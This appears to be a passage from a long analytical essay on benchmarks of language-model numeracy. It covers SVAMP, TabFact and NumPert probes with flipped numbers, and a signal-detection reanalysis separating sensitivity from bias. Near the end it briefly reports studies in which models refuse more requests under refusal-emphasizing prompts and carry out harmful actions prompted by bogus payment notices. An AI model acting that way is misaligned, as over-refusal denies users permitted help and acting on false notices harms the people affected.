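The results from 2020 and 2021 are out of date. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* that GPT-3 solved 66% of SVAMP without special prompting. They tested five newer OpenAI models on 100 randomly chosen SVAMP problems, giving each model every problem five times and grading the answers by hand. GPT-3.5-turbo reached 78.6%, GPT-4o-mini 93.2%, GPT-4.1 92.6%, o3 91.6% and GPT-5 92.4%.

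The last four scores are nearly equal because of the problems rather than the models. Strohmaier and colleagues classed nine of the 100 problems as nonsensical because information was missing or the situation was impossible. Another 17 were solvable but described something unrealistic. For the nonsensical problems, they accepted an answer only if the model repaired the problem or declined to solve it. This is stricter than SVAMP's own answer key, which gives a number as the correct answer. o3 solved the 74 ordinary problems correctly in all five attempts, so all its unacceptable answers came from the other 26.

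Vendrow and colleagues found a similar rate of faults in a different sample. Of 300 SVAMP problems, they removed 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to three more. In one of the three, you have 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, along with 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and must work out how many bags of cookies you have. The answer key had 2 instead of 14. The mistake looks like a by-product of editing, since 2 is the number of cookies in each bag.

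These faults caused about three quarters of the errors that recent models made on the sample. After the cleanup, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On the remaining 273 problems, OpenAI's o1 made no errors at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the most, with 13. A 10% rate of faulty problems matters a great deal when models score above 90%, but it can explain only a small part of Graph2Tree's 56% error rate in 2021.

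### What a good score leaves open

A model can get every edited item right and still lack the ability they test, because editors can write only a few of the possible edits. For example, a contrast set for *Hulk* that lacks the close figure of $108.5 million can't show whether a model subtracts exactly. Gardner and colleagues therefore describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power, meaning that they can reveal only that an ability is missing. Adding an edit to a set can lower a model's consistency but never raise it, so the measured consistency is an upper limit on what a more complete set would show.

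Gardner and colleagues reply that ordinary test sets have the same limitation. They are right, and a contrast set is still the stricter test. But the faulty SVAMP problems show that a model's failures need checking too, since a model that correctly answers 14 to the question about cookie bags would be marked wrong.

Results from Geva and colleagues show that success on one group of edits may imply little about success on another. TASE scored 83.5 on DROP's original questions and 54.8 on their generated ones, with a consistency of 35.7%. Faulty questions exaggerated the drop. On the same mix of edits, TASE scored 65.9 on questions that human checkers had accepted and 57.3 on unchecked ones. After training that included generated edits, its score on the generated questions rose to 66.5 and its consistency to 48.9%, but its score on the contrast set that Gardner and colleagues had written by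 hand barely changed, from 60.4 to 61.1.

Experts may also overlook the edits that matter most. Gardner and colleagues didn't expect experts to find every gap by intuition, and Geva and colleagues object that handwritten edits are expensive and hard to diversify. In *Tailor*, Ross, Wu and colleagues (2021) used a text generator to recreate contrast sets for four language tasks. Only about 10% of the distinct words and word pieces in the generated versions also appeared in the handwritten ones. This suggests the experts covered a small part of the possible wordings, although new words don't necessarily test a new ability.

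Vendrow and colleagues found a weakness that would have been hard for an expert to predict. When asked which of two events in a paragraph happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event in over 85% of cases, sometimes after correctly working out the order. Other models had no such trouble. The edits to DROP that changed "later" to "earlier" test something similar, but Vendrow and colleagues found this failure by reading the models' wrong answers. Editors who follow the rule against looking at models can't get ideas this way.

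There is a good reason for the rule, however. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl criticize the trend towards adversarially built test sets that differ from the training data. They argue that such tests guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that a benchmark should measure. Contrast sets avoid part of this criticism because their editors don't choose items based on a model's errors. The criticism about unfamiliar data applies more directly, as the jump from 43.8% to about 65% on SVAMP suggests.

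Vendrow and colleagues used models' errors to decide what to test, but avoided the selection problem. After noticing the mistake about the second event, they generated new questions in the same format and counted all the results, including the correct answers.

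## What happens when a number in a true statement is changed to make it false?

Researchers wrote the DROP contrast sets and SVAMP by hand, and many of their edits did not change the numbers. Later evaluations use rule-based programs to change the numbers in thousands of true statements, which better isolates the effect of those changes.

### Rules for flipping statements about tables

Akhtar and colleagues used rules of this kind in 2023 to make about 287,000 probes, most of them from TabFact statements. Around 77,000 of them flip the label. To flip the label by changing a numeral, the program draws a random number within 50% of the original and switches between digits and words, so 112 might become "one hundred and forty-four". Other skills have their own rules. Most of the examples below come from a table about the tennis player Rafael Nadal.

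| Skill | Original | Label-preserving probe | Label-flipping probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3rd June, 1986 | 03-06-1986 | 15-01-1999 |
| Scale | 1.85 meters tall | 185 centimeters | 5.2 feet (the right figure is 6.07) |
| Comparison | turned pro after 2000 | after 1995 | before 1990 |
| Negative numbers | a result of -5 million dollars | minus 5 million dollars | 5 million dollars |
| Sorting | in the first quarter of 2018 | none | in the third quarter of 2018 |

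Some of these changes are much easier to detect than others. Another of the scale rules replaces the unit with an unrelated one, and a reader can reject a height of 1.85 kilograms without checking a table. A random replacement for 112 could be 113, which is harder to detect.

Some of the rewordings may not preserve the label. In one of the paper's examples, prize money of $116,111,561 becomes $116.111561e-6 in scientific notation. The exponent should be positive, because as written the amount is about a hundredth of a cent. If the same error occurs throughout the 6,274 probes in scientific notation, a model would be marked wrong for reading them correctly.

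### Results for reworded and flipped statements

Akhtar and colleagues tested ten models. Four had extra training or a special design for numbers, and three were models for tables or for judging whether one text follows from another. They trained these seven on the original statements. They only prompted the other three, the large models FlanT5, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, with either no worked examples (zero-shot) or two (few-shot).

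Most models coped with rewordings much better than with flips, as these average accuracies show.

| Model and skill | Originals → reworded | Originals → flipped |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 (few-shot), numerals | 64.6% → 64.5% | 88.9% → 17.3% |
| GPT-3.5 (few-shot), numerals | 77.6% → 77.2% | 90.6% → 56.8% |
| PaLM 2 (few-shot), numerals | 76.4% → 75.4% | 86.0% → 52.5% |
| DeBERTa, scale | 67.3% → 49.4% | 76.7% → 44.2% |
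| TAPEX, negative numbers | 97.0% → 97.6% | 97.0% → 2.9% |

The clearest case is TAPEX, a model trained to imitate database queries on tables. When removing a minus sign made a true statement false, TAPEX was almost always wrong. Its accuracies with and without the sign add up to almost exactly 100%, which is what we'd expect from a model that gives the same answer either way. Rewordings alone would not have revealed this failure, because TAPEX handled "minus 5 million" as well as "-5 million".

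The two columns are evidently based on different original statements, since FlanT5 scored 64.6% on the originals of the reworded numerals and 88.9% on the originals of the flipped ones. The flips may come mostly from true statements, which few-shot FlanT5 perhaps found easier. Because the two drops are measured from different starting accuracies, only the large differences between them are safe to interpret.

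Special training for numbers didn't help much. The accuracy of LUNA, which reads each number as a single unit, fell from 76.3% to 29.8% on flipped numerals. In contrast, zero-shot FlanT5 got 22.4% of the original arithmetic statements right and 81.1% of the edited ones. Akhtar and colleagues interpret gains like this as a sign that a model is biased towards one label.

Swapping cells in the table so that the correct label changed, while leaving the statements alone, gave a similar result. With two examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 81.8%. A model that read the tables properly should have scored about the same on both versions.

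### How far to trust the published drops

The paper's main results table gives an "accuracy difference" in percent for each model and skill. For few-shot FlanT5 on numerals, the difference is +1.28 for rewordings and -78.37 for flips. For DeBERTa on scale, it is -6.25 for rewordings and -64.58 for flips. These must be relative changes, not percentage points, because one entry in the table is +265 and accuracy can't rise by more than 100 points. A fall from 80% to 40% would therefore count as -50.

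Even read this way, some entries don't match the accuracies in the paper's appendix. DeBERTa's accuracies on scale imply relative changes of about -27 and -42, a much weaker contrast than the reported -6.25 and -64.58. The order in which the researchers averaged over datasets might explain some of the mismatches, but it can't explain why the text gives -2.28 and -45.98 for the table model TAPAS on numerals when the results table has -0.32 and -38.87.

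One entry seems to have the wrong sign. NT5, a model trained on numerical tasks, is listed with a gain of 159.3% on the edited tables, but the appendix shows its accuracy falling from 81.0% to 31.2%. Swapping those two accuracies gives a gain of about that size. The raw accuracies still show that flips lower accuracy more than rewordings do for most models. The individual percentage changes are less reliable, and I wouldn't quote any of them to a decimal place.

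### Edits to claims that fact-checkers investigated

The QuanTemp claims in *NumPert* have longer evidence than TabFact's short tables. Aarnes and Setty excluded claims with a Conflicting verdict and removed summaries from the evidence, leaving 260 true and 604 false claims. They then used a program to edit the numbers in six ways, checked the results by hand, and discarded invalid claims.

The table shows how four models did on the flipped claims when given no worked examples. The top row gives the share of original true claims that each model called true. The other rows give the share of flipped claims that it called false.

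| Edit | Example | GPT-5 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original true claims) | | 76.2% | 75.8% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
| Wrong approximation | 1,025 dollars → about 1200 dollars | 93.5% | 89.4% | 95.3% | 68.2% |
| Range that excludes the figure | 25 percent → between 30 and 40 percent | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.1% | 75.0% |
| Random figure of equal length | 100,000 → 423,823 | 89.2% | 88.7% | 96.7% | 78.9% |
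| Wrong figure in words | 12 → fifteen | 86.4% | 85.0% | 83.6% | 56.8% |
| Minus sign added | 4% → -4% | 33.3% | 25.5% | 54.9% | 25.5% |
| Figure masked | 100,000 → ####### | 19.7% | 21.6% | 25.8% | 11.3% |

The three stronger models caught most of the wrong figures but missed most of the masked ones. GPT-5 and o3 also missed most of the added minus signs. Only 51 claims had a minus sign added, because the rule applies only to percentages, and GPT-5 caught 17 of them (33.3%).

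Wrong figures written in words were harder than random figures, especially for GPT-4o mini. The lower scores could come from the smaller size of the change as much as from a weakness in reading number words. According to the paper's appendix, the program raised a figure by only 10% before writing it in words, although some of the paper's examples show larger changes. It multiplied approximations by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, and random figures are usually even further from the true value.

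GPT-4o mini accepted 93.0% of true claims when their figures were correctly written in words, a higher share than in their original form. It could evidently read the words in most cases, so its trouble with the flips probably had more to do with the size of the change than with reading numbers as words.

Correct ranges were harder than correct number words. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 43.9% of true claims after the program replaced a figure with a range that contained it. Its 93.1% accuracy on wrong ranges may therefore reflect a tendency to answer False rather than numeracy, a question the next section examines.

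In their abstract, Aarnes and Setty report accuracy drops of "up to 62%" for leading proprietary systems. This matches the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash on masked claims with two worked examples in the prompt, from 85.0% to 22.9%, or about 62 percentage points. Other proprietary models had larger drops, including 72.9 points for GPT-4o in the same setting and 74.1 points for GPT-4o mini without examples. Both the abstract's figure and the larger drops remain in the version published in December 2025.

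### Why models accepted the edited claims

Aarnes and Setty also read the reasoning that Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote before answering. They concentrated on flipped claims that a model got wrong at first but right once the prompt included examples of altered numbers. The explanations below are real, but because of this selection we can't tell from them how common each kind of error is.

When a claim contained an added minus sign, the models often treated it as a typo or a stray hyphen and ignored it. That reading is reasonable, and a person who saw "inflation was -2.9%" next to evidence of 2.9% might well do the same, but a strict fact-checker should still reject the claim.

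The models tended to fill in figures that had been masked. One claim was that state offices had bought more than a certain sum in vehicles, with the sum replaced by # signs. Gemini found a figure of more than $11 million in the evidence, treated the mask as a placeholder for it and marked the claim true. Whether a claim with a hidden figure is false is debatable, so this error may be weak evidence of poor numeracy.

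Some errors came from accepting small differences between numbers. In one claim, federal aid was more than $330,000 per reported COVID-19 case in some states, while the figure in the evidence was $300,000. Gemini correctly identified the discrepancy but classified the claim as essentially true, whereas the answer key treated the 10% difference as enough to make it false.

In other cases the reasoning was repetitive. Qwen3-32B spent nearly 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a claim about 34,000 veterans. The evidence gave the figure as 23,000, which the model mentioned 198 times. Its reasoning averaged about 876 tokens on claims it got wrong and 397 on those it got right. Aarnes and Setty call this overthinking, but harder claims could be causing both the longer reasoning and the errors.

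One of the paper's examples of overthinking is puzzling because the claim, as quoted, agrees with the evidence. The claim is that young people took up more than 1 million of more than 2 million work opportunities, and the evidence gives 1.1 million out of 2.5 million. Yet the paper faults the model for not rejecting the claim.

### Warning the model about altered numbers

Adding one true and one false example to the prompt made Llama 3.3-70B more likely to accept both true and false claims. Its accuracy on the original true claims rose from 87.3% to 91.6%, but the share of wrong numbers written as words that it caught fell from 68.5% to 46.5%. GPT-5's rate on the same edit fell much less, from 86.4% to 84.0%.

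A third prompt included a warning that numbers in the evidence might not match the claim, and six short examples, one for each edit, all with the answer False. In one example, the claim is that the Eiffel Tower is "three hundred and fifty-one meters tall", but the evidence gives its height as 330. With this prompt, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning caught 67.6% of masked figures instead of 16.4%, and 76.5% of added minus signs instead of 43.1%.

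Some of this gain must come from simply telling the model how to treat # signs and minus signs. But the same model now accepted only 44.4% of true claims with correct ranges, down from 62.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning improved from 58.8% to 88.2% on minus signs, while its accuracy on unedited true claims fell from 71.5% to 63.1%.

### A newer model, and training on edited claims

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) repeated the six edits on a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro, and found the same pattern. The model detected 90.1% of random figures and 93.4% of wrong ranges, but only 39.2% of added minus signs and 17.0% of masked figures, rates close to GPT-5's.

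They also trained small Qwen3 models on QuanTemp claims. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on unedited claims classified 95.8% of the original true claims as true, but detected only 8.7% of the flipped ones. It had presumably learned to recognize true claims by features that stay the same when a number changes, such as the topic or the wording. When the training data included all six kinds of edit, the same model detected 97.7% of the flipped claims, and a model less than a tenth of its size detected 88.4%.

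Aarnes and Setty conclude that the trained models learned about numbers instead of memorizing the edits. The evidence is good when the edit inserts a wrong figure. A model whose only edited training examples had random figures caught 93.7% of wrong ranges and 76.9% of wrong figures written as words.

The conclusion is weaker for masked figures. A model trained on every edit except masking caught 13.4% of them, while one trained on all six edits caught 100%. Every masked claim is false in both the training and test data, so a model can reach 100% by learning that # means False, without looking at the evidence.

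### Changed numbers in pairs of short sentences

Long evidence makes it hard to tell whether a model misjudged a number or never found it. *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using pairs of short texts. For each of over 28,000 pairs, the model decides whether the second text is true, false, or impossible to determine given the first.

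In one example, Sam had 9 dimes and his dad gave him 7. The statement that Sam now has 16 dimes is true, and changing 16 to 7 makes it false. If the story says only that his dad gave him "more dimes", his total can't be determined. Other pairs test comparisons (Willy has 1400 crayons and Lucy 290, so who has more?) and different ways of writing a quantity, such as 40 mm and 4 cm.

The researchers tested 49 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, without asking them to show their working. For arithmetic, they reported how many of the true, false and undetermined statements each model identified correctly.

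| Model | True | False | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-rl | 91.3% | 40.3% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89.3% | 46.5% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 77.7% | 47.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-instruct | 77.5% | 70.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5% | 77.0% | 37.7% |

DeepSeek-Math did the best of the five models on true statements but recognized well under half of the false ones, even though the wrong answers could be any positive number and so were often far off. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the opposite problem and failed to recognize most of the true statements. Qwen2.5-Math did fairly well on both, but almost never recognized that information was missing.

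Models did much better when they only had to match two ways of writing a number. Qwen2.5-Math got 96.5% of these pairs right, including false ones such as "seventy six shirts" against "16 shirts". Such a model evidently has little trouble noticing a changed number when the two sentences are otherwise the same, so the errors in arithmetic must come mostly from doing the calculation, understanding the story or choosing the answer.

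To vary the numbers and stories separately, Mahendra and colleagues combined each of 500 stories with ten of 500 sets of numbers, making 5,000 further pairs. A story about addition is true only if its numbers add up, so a model can't answer from the story alone. Accuracy varied more between stories than between sets of numbers, which suggests that the wording contributes a good deal to the difficulty. Scores also fell as the numbers grew from below 100 to tens of thousands, except for DeBERTa-v3 on large numbers.

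Changing a number doesn't always make a statement clearly false. If Charles traveled for three hours, one could argue that he also traveled for two. Mahendra and colleagues count "two" as false here but acknowledge that people may disagree. The same ambiguity could affect any probe that lowers a number, unless the statement says "exactly" or the context makes clear that the number is exact.

### Altered figures in finance and medicine

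Company accounts suit this kind of test well because their numbers constrain each other. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash balance must be the same in two places. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) uses the accounts of 43 large American companies, with one figure changed at a time by 0.5% to 20%. The model has to classify the accounts as consistent or inconsistent.

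The main comparison uses 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 altered ones, leaving out cases where the model can't see the altered line. When the prompt listed relationships to check, nine of the fourteen complete model runs wrongly flagged 95% to 100% of the clean accounts. In *NumPert*, by contrast, models accepted too many altered claims. A program that flagged everything would catch all 62 errors and be right 59% of the time, so the number of errors caught is almost meaningless unless the number of false alarms is also reported.

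One run caught every altered set and raised no false alarms. When Panda rounded the figures, as real accounts do, detection fell to 79.0%. Rounding can hide a small change or make a correct total look slightly wrong, so part of this drop comes from the rounded figures rather than the model's arithmetic.

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark of financial misinformation, has a stricter rule for editing news items. The editor must change every figure but keep the companies, the events and the direction of the story. For example, a 12% rise in profit could become a 19% rise but not a fall. This way, a model can't spot the edit from a change in the story.

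Other recent studies look at errors that models make themselves. *VeriFin* (2026) tests whether automatic checkers accept wrong financial claims written by language models. On one set of 92 incorrect claims, four existing methods accepted between 6 and all 92. The paper's own system, which uses formal logic to check claims against company filings, accepted none. A system that rejected every claim would get the same result, because the set contains only incorrect claims.

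In medicine, *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) varies how patient records present the same measurements, without changing the correct answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) offers a closer parallel to changing a number to make a statement false. Experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found five wrong. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Another gave a blood-pressure target that left out 130, a value the guideline includes.

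The wrong threshold is about 3% too high, which is a smaller change than any of the numerical flips in *NumPert* are designed to make. If errors in practice are often this small, they will be much harder for a model to catch than 423,823 in place of 100,000.

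## Does a drop on flipped statements show weak numeracy or a lean towards one answer?

A model that accepts a flipped statement may have failed to notice the wrong figure, or it may answer True when in doubt. The drops in accuracy reported so far don't show which. The right answer is True for the original statements and False for the flipped ones, so a lean towards True raises accuracy on the originals and lowers it on the flips, however well the model understands numbers.

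### Separating sensitivity from response bias

Psychologists face the same problem when they test whether people can hear a faint tone, because a listener who always says yes never misses one. They solve it with signal detection theory, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard formulas.

The theory assumes that each statement gives the model some amount of evidence for True, and that the model answers True when that amount exceeds a threshold. True statements give more evidence on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, while response bias depends on where the threshold lies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of jury research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants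 from innocent ones.

Let H be the share of true statements that the model calls true, and F the share of flipped statements that it calls true. Then sensitivity, d′, and bias, c, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2,

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell true statements from flipped ones. A negative c means a lean towards True, and a positive c a lean towards False.

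The formulas don't work if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of True answers and 1 to each total. With 213 true and 213 flipped statements, a model that always answers False then has an H and an F of 0.0023. Its d′ is 0, which means no sensitivity, and its c is 2.83, which is an extreme lean towards False.

Researchers have recently begun to apply these measures to language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, which tests whether models call a software tool when they need it and not otherwise. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases that need the tool and cases that don't. But Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it most of the time, often when it shouldn't.

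### Reanalyzing the NumPert results

The numeral probes in *NumPert* suit this analysis because each of 213 true claims has two edited versions with a figure written in words, the correct figure in one and a wrong figure in the other. The table gives results for eight of the models, prompted without worked examples. The published change is the model's accuracy on flipped claims minus its accuracy on the original true claims, in percentage points. The last two columns apply the formulas above to the published accuracies.

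| Model | True versions accepted | Flipped versions caught | Published change | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 56.8% | −28.6 | 1.64 | −0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.9% | 58.8% | −25.6 | 1.30 | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.6% | 56.3% | −25.4 | 1.10 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 86.4% | 68.5% | −18.8 | 1.58 | −0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 73.2% | −6.8 | 1.47 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 83.6% | +0.9 | 1.81 | +0.07 |
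| o3 | 77.5% | 85.0% | +9.2 | 1.79 | +0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 86.4% | +10.2 | 1.84 | +0.18 |

Going by the published change, GPT-4o mini is the least robust model and GPT-5 is the most robust. Their sensitivities are much closer, at 1.64 and 1.84. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference in sensitivity is about 0.21, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in bias is about eight times its standard error.

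Ranking the models by their published changes gives exactly the same order as ranking them by c, even when the other three models in the paper's main results are included. The match is expected because, on matched claims, accuracy on the flips minus accuracy on the true versions is (1 − F) − H, and both this difference and c are zero when H and F add up to 1. An unbiased model therefore shows no drop, however poor its sensitivity, so a model that guessed at random would look perfectly robust.

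Ranking the models by sensitivity (d′) gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy lost. GPT-4o lost far less accuracy than Llama 3.3-70B, but its d′ is slightly lower. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 lost similar amounts of accuracy, but GPT-4o mini was considerably better at telling true claims from flipped ones.

### Bias depends on the test as well as the model

GPT-4o mini leaned slightly towards False on the unedited claims (c = +0.21), which is evidence against a general habit of answering True. It accepted 85.4% of the true claims and rejected 93% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of 2.53.

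A likely reason for the change is that the flipped claims are harder to reject. The program raised each figure by only 10% and left the rest of the claim true, whereas an ordinary false claim may be wrong in several ways. If GPT-4o mini used the same threshold for accepting both kinds of claim, it would accept many more flipped claims than ordinary false ones. The formula measures bias from the midpoint between the two groups, so c would become negative even though the threshold had not changed. Dong and colleagues make the same point about tests with two labels, where the measured bias depends on the mix of examples and isn't comparable across tests.

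GPT-5's sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.38 on the unedited claims to 1.84 on the numeral probes, despite the published gain of 10 points. It was less able to distinguish false claims from true ones when only a number was wrong, but its lean towards answering False kept its accuracy on the flips high.

In other cases, a drop in accuracy does come with very low sensitivity. In the 2026 follow-up by Aarnes and Setty, for example, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on unedited claims caught 7.4% of wrong figures written as words, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. Training on all six kinds of edit raised d′ to about 3.3. Both values use the unedited true claims for H, so they are less well matched than those in the table, but a change of threshold alone can't explain a difference this large.

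### What the formulas assume

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of statement. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers alone can't show whether this is true. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well the probability a model gave its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones, and found unequal spreads in all three models tested. The ratio of the spread for wrong answers to the spread for right ones was between 0.52 and 0.84, where equal spreads would give 1.

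Unequal spreads could change the comparison between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5. If the evidence for flipped claims is 0.6 times as spread out as the evidence for true ones, a version of d′ that allows for this gives GPT-4o mini 1.91 and GPT-5 1.70, reversing their order. If the evidence for true claims has the smaller spread, by the same factor, GPT-5 is well ahead, at 1.87 to 1.28. Nobody knows which assumption fits these models on this task, so their sensitivities can reasonably be called close only if the spreads are about equal.

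Confidence ratings would help, because they let an evaluator calculate H and F at several thresholds and estimate the spreads. They can also reveal sensitivity that a strong bias hides. In a pilot for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages. None called more than 16% of the AI messages AI-written. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked a random AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5.4-mini, the range was 20% to 34%. Reluctance to answer "AI" wouldn't by itself push this figure below 50%, so GPT-5.4-mini's ratings must have followed the wrong cues.

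Another option is to show the model the true and flipped versions together and ask which is correct. A general lean towards True or False then has no effect, although the model may favor whichever version comes first, so the order has to vary. Under the equal-spread assumption, GPT-4o mini should choose correctly about 88% of the time and GPT-5 about 90%. Both might do better, since seeing the versions side by side reveals which number to check.

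### How many pairs did the models get right?

The share of pairs in which a model judges both versions correctly is easier to interpret and doesn't assume normal curves. It is the same measure as contrast consistency when each set has two items. Aarnes and Setty don't report this share, but the accuracies they report limit the values it can take.

Let a be the accuracy on the true versions and b the accuracy on the flipped ones. The model can't get more pairs right than it gets true versions right, or than it gets flipped versions right, so the share is at most min(a, b). It fails on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the pairs, which happens if its errors never fall on the same pair. This leaves at least a + b − 1 right, or zero if that is negative. So

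max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share of pairs right ≤ min(a, b).

GPT-4o mini got between 50% and 57% of the 213 pairs right (106 to 121 pairs), and GPT-5 got between 63% and 77% right (135 to 164 pairs). The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5 certainly got more pairs right.

This is compatible with the two models having similar sensitivities, because a lean towards one answer makes a model get fewer pairs right. If GPT-4o mini had the same d′ but no bias, it would judge about 79% of each kind of claim correctly and get at least 59% of the pairs right. GPT-5 without bias would judge about 82% of each kind correctly. By this calculation, more than half of the gap in average accuracy between the two models comes from bias.

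The better measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who uses a model to check claims should care more about the pairs, because a lean towards one answer causes mistakes whatever its origin. d′ is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the model can detect a wrong number. The quantity a + b − 1 equals H − F, which Stanislaw and Todorov list among the scores that mix sensitivity with bias.

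### Does a prompt with flipped examples improve sensitivity?

The same analysis helps interpret the prompt that warned models about altered numbers and gave six examples, all with the answer False. Aarnes and Setty tried this prompt on two models, each with and without written reasoning. Here are the results for the numeral probes before and after they added the warning and examples.

| Model | True versions accepted | Flipped versions caught | d′ | c |
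|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.9% → 72.7% | 58.8% → 73.7% | 1.30 → 1.24 | −0.43 → +0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 85.0% → 77.6% | 78.2% → 90.1% | 1.82 → 2.05 | −0.13 → +0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% → 81.7% | 83.6% → 85.0% | 1.81 → 1.94 | +0.07 → +0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.8% → 63.4% | 82.6% → 86.9% | 1.52 → 1.46 | +0.18 → +0.39 |

When Qwen3-32B answered without written reasoning, the prompt made it reject 15 points more of the flipped claims, but also 13 points more of the true versions. Its published drop shrank from 25.6 points to 5.6 because the prompt removed its lean towards True, while its sensitivity (d′) barely changed. None of the four changes in d′ is much larger than its standard error.

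The published changes can be misleading, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. Its reported gain on wrong ranges rose from 18.89 points to 27.88, but the share of wrong ranges it caught rose only from 90.43% to 90.96%. The gain is measured against its accuracy on the original true claims, and nearly all of the increase came from an 8.46-point fall in that accuracy. The model also accepted fewer correct ranges, and its d′ on ranges fell from 1.60 to 1.46.

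The same model did improve on added minus signs, catching 45 of the 51 altered claims, up from 30. Measured against the unedited true claims, d′ rose from 0.79 to 1.52, so a general lean towards False can't explain the whole gain. The size of the gain is uncertain because there are so few claims (the 95% confidence intervals for the two detection rates are roughly 45% to 71% and 77% to 95%). The probes also include no true claims with a correctly added minus sign, so a model that had learned to reject every added minus sign would have improved too.

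Other research suggests that prompts often work by shifting the threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests with eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering. The kind of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on how well the models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence is stronger for the ten open models.

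A warning can even be followed by slightly worse discrimination. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated tools and asked them to act on false notices, such as bogus payment requests, and on matching genuine ones. After a simple warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 7% of the harmful requests, down from 29%, but only 48% of the legitimate ones, down from 89%. By the formulas above, its d′ fell from 1.78 to 1.43.

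### Labels that a careful reader could dispute

Signal detection analysis assumes that the answer key is correct. If a model's standard for what makes a statement false consistently differs from the one used in the key, the difference will look like bias or poor sensitivity.

The results on masked claims are the clearest example. GPT-5 called 80.3% of the masked claims true, compared with 76.2% of the unedited true claims. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 88.7% and 85.4%. The models were apparently judging the rest of the claim, which was true.

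Aarnes and Setty label these claims False, and in their follow-up they explain that masking makes a claim false "through the omission of its numerical values". It seems more natural to say that a claim with a hidden figure can't be checked. When Gemini reassessed the claim about state vehicles after being shown the flipped examples, its response likewise described the claim as "inherently un-verifiable", then gave the answer False, the only alternative to True.

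This one label greatly affects the headline results. In the follow-up, GPT-5.4 Pro caught 74.0% of all flipped claims, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on every edit caught 97.7%. Without the masked claims, the averages would be roughly 87% and 97%, and the smaller model's lead would shrink from 24 points to 10.

Evaluators could offer a third answer for claims that can't be checked, but some models may rarely use it. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025), Llama 3.1 chose "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims it judged directly from its own knowledge. Qwen2.5-Math, however, almost never recognized undetermined statements in the tests by Mahendra and colleagues.

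Whether an approximation counts as correct depends on how far off it is allowed to be. In the labels from Akhtar and colleagues, an "about" figure for *Hulk*'s running time counts as correct when it is 13% off, but another counts as incorrect when it is 9% off. The rules in *NumPert* leave a wider gap between right and wrong, because every false approximation is at least 40% off before rounding. But rounding can also move a supposedly correct approximation far from the original number. If the program rounds 14 to the nearest ten, it gives "about 10", which is 29% too low. Aarnes and Setty checked the edited claims by hand and may have removed such cases.

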